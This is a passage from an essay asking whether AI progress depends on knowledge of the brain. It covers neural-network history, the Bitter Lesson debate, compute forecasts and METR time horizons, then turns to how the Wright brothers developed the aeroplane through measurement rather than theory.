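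The balance would change if the search could produce better language models, which would then guide the search better. Zhang and colleagues designed their system with this in mind, since an agent that can rewrite any code could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own model. They left this for future work because training a model takes a lot of computation. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent reduction in Gemini's training time is a small step in that direction, but it didn't make the model more capable.

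## Has large-scale training replaced knowledge of the brain?

Engineers trained the language models that guide these searches before anyone could explain how the brain produces language. But the networks inside those models derive from early descriptions of neurons, and researchers disagree about how much knowledge of the brain still contributes to AI.

### What AI took from neuroscience

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active. In the form engineers later adopted, each input *x* has a weight *w*, and the neuron compares the weighted sum with a threshold θ:

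output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, the neuron fires only if both inputs are active. With a threshold of 1, either input is enough. Today's networks still use the weighted sum but replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a function that gradient descent can use.

From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a neural network with alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. One layer repeated the same detectors across the whole image, and each unit in the next layer responded if any of several neighbouring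 detectors did.

This repetition is the basis of convolutional networks, and it greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 points and the next layer has as many units. Connecting every point to every unit takes 100 million weights, while a single 3 × 3 detector repeated across the image takes nine.

It is less clear whether experience replay came from the study of the brain. A program that uses it stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them, because successive moments in a game are so alike that training on them in order works badly. DeepMind used the technique in the network that learned Atari games in the 2010s and called it biologically inspired, since the brains of sleeping rats replay patterns of activity from earlier in the day. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in 1992 to get more learning out of each experience,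 two years before the best-known experiment on sleeping rats.

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning as a whole owes a good deal to the study of animals. Much of that study was psychology, which describes how animals behave but explains little about the mechanisms in their brains. Neuroscience has also borrowed from computer science. Computer scientists worked out in the 1980s how a program could learn from errors in its predictions of reward, and in the 1990s neuroscientists used their equations to explain the firing of dopamine neurons.

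So AI borrowed some general principles and a few simplified mechanisms. It never had a map of a brain to copy.

### What came from elsewhere

Backpropagation came from calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train networks with several layers. Take a network with two weights in a row, where hidden = *u* × input and output = *v* × hidden. If the input is 1, *u* is 2 and *v* is 3, the output is 6. If it should have been 5, the slopes of the squared error are

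slope for *v* = 2 × (6 − 5) × hidden = 4

slope for *u* = 2 × (6 − 5) × *v* × input = 6

In backpropagation, the slope for a connection *u* depends on the strength of a later connection *v*. A brain that learned this way would have to send the exact strengths of later connections back to earlier ones, and nobody has found the wiring for that. Francis Crick raised this objection in 1989. Brains could still be doing something related, because Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn some tasks when the backward signals pass through fixed random weights instead. Even so, engineers did not learn backpropagation from brains.

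Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. They were working on translation and wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, which suits AI chips. For each word *i*, the network computes three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Word *i* then gives word *j* the weight

exp(*q*_i · *k*_j / √*d*) / Σ_m exp(*q*_i · *k*_m / √*d*)

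where *d* is the length of the query and key lists and the sum runs over all the words *m* that word *i* can draw on. The network adds up the values in these proportions. If the scores for three words, after division by √*d*, are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Engineers call this attention, and Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks as "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. The resemblance is slight, because a person attends to a few things and ignores the rest, while a transformer processing 1,000 words scores up to a million pairs of them. Zador and colleagues also note that transformers lack recurrence, the looping connections that brains rely on to handle sequences.

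The training task, predicting the next word, comes from information theory. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its error is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/4 gives an error of two bits and a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one. Some neuroscientists think that brains also constantly predict their inputs, but the formula didn't require their theory.

### The case for NeuroAI

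Zador wrote the 2023 paper with 26 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning. They argue that AI needs neuroscience again and propose an "embodied Turing test" to guide the work. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates.

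They rely partly on Moravec, who thought that abstract reasoning evolved recently and depends on much older abilities to perceive and move. If he was right, an engineer who built a mouse would have done most of the work of building a person. They also think animals cope with surprises better than artificial networks do. A network that has mastered the video game *Breakout* can fail badly if somebody changes a few pixels.

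Brains also use far less energy. By their figures, training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a 30-year-old's brain has used about 5 megawatt-hours, roughly a 200th as much. They attribute this efficiency partly to neurons that fire rarely and partly to recurrence. This is a good reason to study brains to make AI use less energy, but it doesn't show that AI that uses a lot of energy will fail.

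Their historical argument is open to question. They acknowledge that when neuroscience guides AI today, the findings are often decades old, and that the two fields exchange ideas much less than they used to. They call this a missed opportunity, but AI made some of its fastest progress during the same period, so the reduced exchange could equally be a sign that engineers needed knowledge of the brain less.

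The order in which AI has gained abilities also counts against Zador and colleagues. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a September 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that AI could already solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, but could not keep learning throughout its life, which every mammal can. Engineers evidently did not have to reproduce a mouse's abilities before they could build AI that solves such problems. Zador and colleagues could answer that lifelong learning is exactly the sort of ability they expected AI to lack.

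### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) also made the best-known argument for computation over human knowledge, in *The Bitter Lesson*. He claimed that AI research had repeatedly followed the same course over 70 years. Researchers build what they know into their programs, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes them. These general methods, search and learning, do better in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper.

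He gave four examples:

- **Chess.** Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. In 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game. About 20 years after Kasparov's defeat, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded.
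- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Vision.** As in Clune's example, networks that learned from data replaced hand-written edge detectors. The only knowledge of vision that people still built in was convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

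Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" concludes that researchers should stop building "how we think we think" into AI systems. In his examples, the knowledge that large-scale computation outperformed was mostly about chess, Go and phonetics, or came from researchers reflecting on their own minds. Hardly any of it came from measurements of neurons. Convolution, which survived in his vision example, traces back to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cat vision. The essay is therefore evidence against writing the contents of a mind by hand, but much weaker evidence against borrowing a mechanism from the brain.

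Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that machine learning still depended on human ingenuity. People no longer wrote rules for recognising objects, but they designed the networks, chose how to train them and labelled the data. His main example was convolution, which builds into a network the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would require many orders of magnitude more computation in training. He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for changes in lighting, but nobody had built that correction into the network.

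KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) agrees with Brooks and Shimon Whiteson, another critic, and says it is hard to imagine networks without convolution performing as well as the leading ones. In autumn 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and gave them to an ordinary transformer. It did worse than a good convolutional network when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million.

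That supports both men to some extent. Built-in knowledge greatly reduced the amount of data needed, as Brooks said, but it became unnecessary once there was enough data, as Sutton predicted. Which of them is right about general AI depends on whether there is enough data for a system to learn everything that isn't built in.

The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that favour Sutton. One found that 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference adhered strongly to his principles, although this is better evidence of what researchers chose to work on than of what would have worked. In the other, which compared ways to improve a family of reinforcement learning methods, general techniques for stabilising gradient descent did significantly better than techniques designed for reinforcement learning.

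### How general are today's models?

Astral Codex Ten measures recent progress by time horizons, which come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve in which the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The constant *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 per cent, so *h* is the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that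 its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

A model's horizon measures the length of the tasks it can do, not their variety. A model could have a long horizon and still be poor at work that is hard to grade automatically. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, described such a gap to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models did very well on hard tests, yet one might fix a bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

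Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a student who also did well after only 100 hours of practice to have the better career. Sutskever suspected that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests. If so, the scores would overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that general AI had already arrived. They considered the language models of the time flawed examples of it, much as the first electronic computers were flawed but general-purpose. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, disagreed in October 2025, telling Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that nobody could yet employ an AI agent as they would an intern. He guessed that fixing the agents' faults would take ten years, a number he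 said came from intuition.

Sutskever objected to the term "AGI", remarking that "a human being is not an AGI" because people lack most knowledge and learn what they need as they go (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). If general AI means a system that already matches people in nearly all domains, a fast learner that knows little would not qualify at first. A model that knows a great deal but learns slowly might come closer to qualifying and still be less useful after a year of work.

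### Learning from less, and continuing to learn

Language models train on far more language than people encounter. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would hear about 160 million by age 15. Llama 3 therefore had about 70,000 times as much language, but Sutskever still thought that a 15-year-old understands what they know more deeply than language models do.

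Children also take in data through their senses. LeCun estimates that a child's optic nerves carry about 10^14 bytes in the first four years, assuming about two million fibres in total, each carrying a byte a second for 16,000 waking hours. That is about twice as much data as 15 trillion tokens of text. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so the volume of visual data can hardly explain why human learning is so efficient.

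Models can learn some abilities from much less text than others. The BabyLM challenge of 2023 limited its entrants to 100 million words, and its best models beat some models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and basic language understanding. Nobody has trained a model with the broad knowledge and problem-solving ability of a leading model on so little text.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that models may learn much more per word from a prompt than from training data. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters per token of training data. When it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, some 35 million times as much. But these figures measure storage space rather than learning. Llama 3 chooses each token from a list of about 128,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits of new information, however much memory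 the model uses to represent it.

A language model's temporary data disappear when the conversation ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton complains that the model's weights never change while people are using it. An interviewer points out that assistants now keep memories about their users, but Sutton does not count that as learning.

The obvious solution, training a model further on whatever it meets, tends to overwrite old lessons with new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the formula output = *a* × input + *b* shows how it can happen. Suppose a system has learned to turn 1 into 5 and 2 into 8, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. Then the first rule changes, so that 1 should give 7. If the system trains only on the new example, gradient descent raises both parameters equally until *a* = 4 and *b* = 3. Now 1 gives 7, but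 2 gives 11. The values *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 would have satisfied both rules, but nothing in the new example steers training toward them.

Sutton considers it "totally curable", though he has a stake in that claim: he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton's group has published a related method, continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used units so that a network can keep learning. The published tests used image recognition and simulated robots, not large language models.

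Javed argues for such agents on the grounds that the world contains too much to prepare for. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, experts would have to work out what artificial data to use. An agent that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. When the interviewer objected that some self-driving cars learn mainly in simulation, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct their errors.

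### The contribution of human writing

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are poor evidence that a search could find intelligence from scratch. That text contains facts, arguments, computer programs and worked solutions produced by brains that had already evolved.

If people composed the 11 trillion words in Llama 3's training text at 20 words a minute, the writing took about a million years. Brains that run at 10^15 FLOP/s would have performed 3 × 10^28 FLOP in that time. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. On these rough assumptions, the writers' brains did about 5,000 times as much computation as the chips, even without counting the years the writers spent learning or the evolution of their brains. Duplicated and machine-written text would lower this ratio, but it would have to fall a long way before the writers' share of the total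 computation became small.

Karpathy's experience at OpenAI is close to a direct test of this question. In the 2010s he worked on agents meant to learn to use web pages by pressing keys, clicking a mouse and receiving rewards. The agents started with no knowledge and almost never earned a reward, so they had little to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start from a language model.

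The best evidence that large-scale training can replace knowledge of the brain is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It studied no human games, yet surpassed the strongest programs of the time. Sutton felt vindicated. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, which let it simulate any move and determine with certainty who had won, and nobody can write down the rules of ordinary life in that form.

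Sutton does not consider language models a clear victory for the Bitter Lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, which fits the lesson, but they also depend on human knowledge, and the amount of text on the internet is limited. He told Patel that he expected systems that learn from experience to surpass language models. When Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model, Sutton answered that nothing rules it out in principle, but that in practice researchers become locked into the approach that uses human knowledge.

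On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel later compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was not a dead end for civilisation. This is a good answer for someone who wants to build general AI, because engineers are free to use the text, but it does not support the claim that computation alone is enough.

### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Karpathy called it "crappy evolution" because it gives an AI system a starting point from which reinforcement learning becomes possible, as evolution does for animals. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have supplied most of that ability. Karpathy did not propose rerunning evolution, because he had no idea how to do it. He thought that imitating documents produced something more like a ghost than an animal.

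Patel objected that evolution doesn't hand down knowledge in the way pretraining does. Like Kurzweil, he pointed to the small size of the genome, which must mostly contain instructions for growing a brain that can learn. Karpathy accepted this up to a point. He said that during pretraining a model picks up facts and also develops general procedures for recognising and continuing patterns, including ways to learn from examples in its prompt. He mentioned experiments in which a network that had seen many sets of points on straight lines learned to fit a new line, apparently by something like gradient descent inside its layers.

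Only these general procedures resemble what Patel thinks evolution provided. Karpathy would like to remove the facts, which he suspects models rely on too much, and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody has yet shown how much ability a model would retain without those facts.

Sutskever thought pretraining somewhat resembled both childhood and evolution, but that evolution "might actually have an edge". He recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that evolution had built in something like a value function, which tells an agent how well it is doing long before the final result. He was not sure that a model could get this from text. One patient is weak evidence, but the story illustrates how knowledge of the brain might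 still suggest what an AI system lacks.

Sutton rejects the premise that imitation is a good foundation. He told Patel that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, while a language model learns only what a person would say. Patel answered that people pass on complicated skills, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a thin layer on top of the learning that all animals do, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Zador and colleagues would probably agree with that, but Sutton, unlike them, wants engineers to build in only the method of learning.

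### Cotra's forecast after six years

If computation matters more than anything else, people should be able to predict AI's progress by measuring it. Cotra's 2020 forecast is the most thorough attempt. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP was only one of her estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The medians and weights, from the summary by Epoch AI, are as follows:

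| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A network as fast as the brain, which can judge its performance within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| The same network, if judging takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| The same network, if judging takes weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
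| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all of these estimates are too low. She then combined the estimates with trends in spending, prices and algorithms, and put the chance of transformative AI at about 8 per cent by 2030 and 47 per cent by 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing what one needs is almost no help in estimating what the other needs. A brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted that general AI would arrive in the year computers first used 20 watts. He also thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, which would make the calculation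 irrelevant.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast in 2026. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who had checked it and a later version by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI. What matters in the model is "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table shows its yearly growth. The forecast of 2.8 for computation follows from the other two:

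| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a large training run | × 2.8 | × 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | × 1.3 | × 3.0 |
| Effective compute | × 3.6 | × 10.7 |

Over five years, the forecast rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the observed rate by about 140,000. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and 10^35 is a little above the median of Cotra's most heavily weighted estimate. Growing from 10^23 to 10^35 would take almost 22 years at the forecast rate, but less than 12 at the observed rate. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the model's forecast date moved to 2030.

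Cotra had said that algorithms were the part of her model she had studied least. Her main source, a study of ImageNet classifiers, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress than this because a benchmark gives researchers an easy target. Her caution explains only part of the error, since 1.7 is also well short of 3.0. Alexander explains the error by saying that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems, where researchers have not yet found the easy savings.

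Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's record is mixed. No new approach has made the old measurements obsolete, and performance has continued to improve fairly predictably with effective compute. But Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra did. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander rejects this, but credits nostalgebraist with noticing how little research supported the forecast's figure for algorithms.

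These results test Cotra's growth predictions but not her anchors. Nobody can check how much computation transformative AI requires until somebody builds it, and a date that matches what people in the field now expect is still unconfirmed. Yudkowsky's objection to using biology to set the target therefore still stands.

By Crox's figures, algorithms account for slightly less than half of the growth, and computation for the rest. Algorithms account for a larger share of the forecast's error, about three-quarters when measured in orders of magnitude. The two contributions are hard to separate, because researchers need large computers to find out which algorithms work, and some algorithms help only in large networks.

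Even a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is far too large for more chips alone to explain the progress. The gain reflects a great deal of new knowledge, mostly about how to design and train artificial networks, which researchers acquired by experimenting on those networks. Allen and Greaves expected advances in software to require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which they thought the complexity brake would delay. The software improved quickly without that understanding, although developers had a vast supply of human writing to train it on.

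## What did the inventors of the aeroplane understand?

The comparison with flight depends on what the inventors of the aeroplane did and did not understand. By 1903 they could predict how much weight a wing would carry and keep a machine balanced in the air, but they could not explain where lift comes from or how a bird flaps its wings.

### Cayley separates lift from propulsion

A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward, and for centuries most would-be inventors tried to copy this with flapping machines. In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley separated the two jobs. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he engraved a silver disc with the forces on a wing on one side and, on the other, an aircraft with a fixed wing, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith, whom History of Information cites, treats this separation as the crucial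 step.

Ten years later Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation*, reduced the whole problem to driving a surface against the air with enough power for it to carry a given weight. He divided the air's push on a tilted wing into an upward part, which carries the weight, and a backward part, which the engine has to overcome. For a wing at six degrees that carries 200 pounds, the backward part is

200 × sin 6° = 21 pounds

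Overcoming the wing's 21 pounds of drag at 35 feet per second takes 21 × 35 = 735 foot-pounds per second, or 1.3 horsepower, ignoring the drag of everything else.

Cayley based his figure for flying speed partly on birds. He had weighed and measured many, and found that a rook has about a square foot of wing for each pound of weight and flies at about 34.5 feet per second. The theory of his day was no help, because it put the force on a plate at six degrees to the wind at about 1 per cent of the force on the same plate facing the wind, while French experiments had found 40 per cent. He suspected that a curved wing worked differently from a flat plate, and offered an explanation that he admitted might be wrong.

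He thought that people now needed only an engine with more power for its weight than muscle, and that steam could already provide one. His own numbers don't quite support the claim about steam. By the calculation above, one horsepower would carry about 150 pounds. His proposed one-horsepower engine would have weighed 153 to 163 pounds with its fire and an hour's coal and water, so it could not have lifted its own weight.

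### Lilienthal's curved wings

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied storks and measured the forces on curved surfaces, mostly by swinging the surfaces through the air on a rotating arm. He published the results in 1889 in a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation.

His main discovery was that the force of the air leans further forward on a curved surface than on a flat plate, where it acts at right angles to the surface. This gives the curved surface more lift and less drag. Other investigators doubted this, but Wilbur Wright reported a test that supported it in his lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). The Wrights flew a 108-pound glider as a kite at 13 degrees. If the force had been at right angles to the wings, the horizontal pull from the wings alone should have been over 24 pounds. They measured 23 pounds, including the drag of the frame and wires.

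Lilienthal also made some 2,000 glides, balancing by shifting his body. The Wrights estimated that he spent only about five hours in the air over five years. He died after a fall in 1896. Studying birds gave him the best wing data of his time, but it led him to expect that powered machines would flap. He built two with moving wing tips, and neither achieved powered flight.

### Maxim's and Langley's engines

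Two richer experimenters concentrated on power. One was Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, who built a steam-driven machine weighing 8,000 pounds and ran it along a track with guard rails to hold it down. In 1894 it lifted, broke through a guard rail and was wrecked. Wilbur Wright considered this proof that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, and blamed the failure on Maxim's inability to balance and steer. According to *The Early History of the Airplane*, by Wright and Wright, Maxim gave up after spending $100,000.

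Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-driven models in 1896, one of them for nearly 4,700 feet, according to the Linda Hall Library. He then built a full-sized version, the Aerodrome, with government money. His assistant, Charles Manly, developed its engine from another engineer's design, which produced 6 to 8 horsepower. In a letter quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, Manly reported that his engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds. He tried to fly the Aerodrome on 7 October and 8 December 1903, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*. Both times he took off from a houseboat on the Potomac and ended up in the river.

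| Machine | Weight (pounds) | Horsepower | Horsepower per 100 pounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | about 360 | 4.5 | Broke loose and crashed |
| Langley, 1903 | 750 | 52 | 6.9 | Fell into the river twice |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 750 | 12 | 1.6 | Flew four times |

The machine that flew had by far the least power for its weight.

The first failure may have started with the launching catapult, but the Aerodrome had deeper faults. The historian Peter Jakab explains in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that the tail moved only up and down and the rudder in the middle of the fuselage had little effect. Langley had also simply enlarged his models. If every dimension of a machine grows fourfold, its weight grows 64-fold but the cross-section of each strut only 16-fold, so every square inch of strut carries four times the load. Engineers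 who tested the restored wings in 1981 found that the wings twisted so easily that they would very probably have collapsed in flight. Pilots briefly flew a modified Aerodrome in 1914, but even with an 80-horsepower engine nobody could turn it by more than a few degrees.

### Wing warping

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, worked on balance first. Lilienthal's method of shifting his weight could not work on a large machine, because gusts push harder on bigger wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. The brothers twisted the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other and produced more lift. This correcting force grows with the size of the wings and the speed of the wind, just as the disturbance does. They tried wing warping, as the technique is called, on a kite in 1899 and on a glider in 1900.

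It is uncertain whether the Wrights got the idea from birds. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, that buzzards seemed to recover from gusts by twisting the tips of their wings. But in 1941 Orville wrote that he could think of nothing they had first learned from birds. By his account, they worked out a principle and then watched to see whether birds used it. Wilbur's letter is the better evidence, since he wrote it within a year of the kite. Even so, watching buzzards could not show them how to warp a rigid pair of wings braced with struts and wires. The mechanical idea for that came to Wilbur as he twisted a cardboard box.

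Practice exposed problems that no bird-watcher had reported. In free flight, the wing at the steeper angle also had more drag, so it slowed down and sank, and the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical tail made this worse. The brothers eventually fixed the problem with a movable rudder that worked with the warping. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some against winds of 36 miles an hour.

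### The lift equation

Experimenters of the time calculated lift with the equation

L = *k* × V² × A × *c*

L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The number *k*, Smeaton's coefficient, is the force on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient *c* is the lift of a wing at a given angle divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind.

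The Wrights designed their 1901 glider with the accepted value of *k*, 0.005, and a value of *c* from Lilienthal's table, 0.545 at three degrees. With 308 square feet of wing and a wind of 17 miles per hour, this gives

0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 = 243 pounds

which was just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240. In the event, the wind would not support even the glider alone, which weighed 100, and Wilbur Wright put the lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

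He suspected several errors at once. Their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, *k* was too large, and Lilienthal's 0.545 was almost 50 per cent above what new experiments gave. The brothers later settled on 0.0033 for *k*, which NASA compares with a modern value of 0.00326. With all three corrections the calculation becomes

0.0033 × 14.8² × 308 × 0.363 = 81 pounds

or one third of 243, so these errors can account for the whole shortfall.

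To find out what was wrong with the tables, the brothers first mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel that could turn freely. If Lilienthal's figures and *k* were right, the forces would balance and the wheel would stay still. The wheel turned, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes, but the device was too crude to measure the error.

So in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel. A balance inside it compared the lift of a small model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. This gave *c* directly, so they didn't need to know *k* or the exact wind speed. They tabulated nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5, which is over 900 measurements if they tested every shape at every angle.

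The Wrights measured more force on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to every earlier measurement, and they almost doubted their balance. They checked the result with a weather vane that had two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If the result was right, the vane would not settle pointing straight into the wind, because any small turn would increase the force on the plate that was already pushing it round. The vane behaved as predicted.

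According to NASA, Lilienthal was mostly not to blame. His figures were correct for the wing shape he had tested, but they did not apply to wings with very different proportions. The Wrights used their own table for the 1902 glider, and it performed as they had calculated.

### The 1903 Flyer in numbers

The Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. On its first flight it moved through the air at a little over 45 feet per second, or 30.7 miles per hour. For level flight the lift had to equal the weight:

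0.0033 × 30.7² × 510 × *c* = 750

This gives *c* = 0.47, so the pilot had to hold the wings at an angle that gave about that lift coefficient. If the brothers had still used 0.005, they would have concluded that 337 square feet of wing was enough, but wings of that size would have lifted only 495 pounds at the same speed.

The Wright brothers found propellers harder to design than wings. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb, even after a century of ships' propellers. The brothers decided to treat a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, and argued for months until they could calculate the forces from their own tables. Their propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

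No manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, so the Wrights built one with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it running in six weeks. They wanted 8 horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, and got 12. They were delighted, and learned only later that an engine of that size should have given more than twice as much.

By their measurements the drive chains wasted 5 per cent of the power, so the propellers delivered

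12 × 0.95 × 0.66 = 7.5 horsepower

At 45 feet per second, 7.5 horsepower gives 7.5 × 550 / 45 = 92 pounds of thrust, so the Flyer could stay up only if its drag was less than about an eighth of its weight. With propellers no better than Langley's, it would have needed a 16-horsepower engine to produce the same thrust.

On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second failure, the brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds and the last 59. They still could not turn reliably. Their 1904 machine sometimes tipped over sideways while circling, whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully fix this until September 1905.

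### What was still unknown

The Wrights could calculate how much lift a wing would give because they had measured it, but they had no theory that predicted the number. The modern explanation relies on circulation, the tendency of air to move faster over the top of a wing than underneath. For each unit of the wing's length from tip to tip,

lift = ρ × V × Γ

where ρ is the density of the air and Γ, the circulation, is roughly the difference in speed between top and bottom multiplied by the width of the wing from front to back. The Flyer's wings carried about 1.5 pounds per square foot. Working backwards from that, the air went over the top about 9 miles an hour faster than underneath, on average.

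The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta, who became interested in the subject through Lilienthal's glides, published a first calculation of this kind in 1902. Nikolai Joukowski in Russia proved the general formula in 1906, and by the end of the First World War Ludwig Prandtl in Göttingen had extended the theory to wings of limited length. Prandtl's extension explained why Lilienthal's table had failed on wings of other proportions. The Wright brothers had avoided that problem in 1901 by testing small models of many shapes.

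Knowledge of birds was even less complete. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that what holds soaring birds up "is not definitely known", though he was almost certain it was rising air. He added that the answer hardly mattered, since whatever held up a bird would hold up a machine too. Flapping is harder to explain than soaring. Biologists didn't describe one of the main sources of lift in insects, a vortex along the front edge of the wing, until 1996, and there is still no comprehensive theory of flapping flight.

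Of the three kinds of understanding, the Wrights had general principles, many of them in the form of measured numbers. They knew little about the detailed mechanisms of a bird and had nothing like a complete map of one. They searched systematically through wing shapes in their wind tunnel, but they did not get their principles by brute force, because they chose the shapes to show what caused the differences in performance.

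### Did engines or control set the date?

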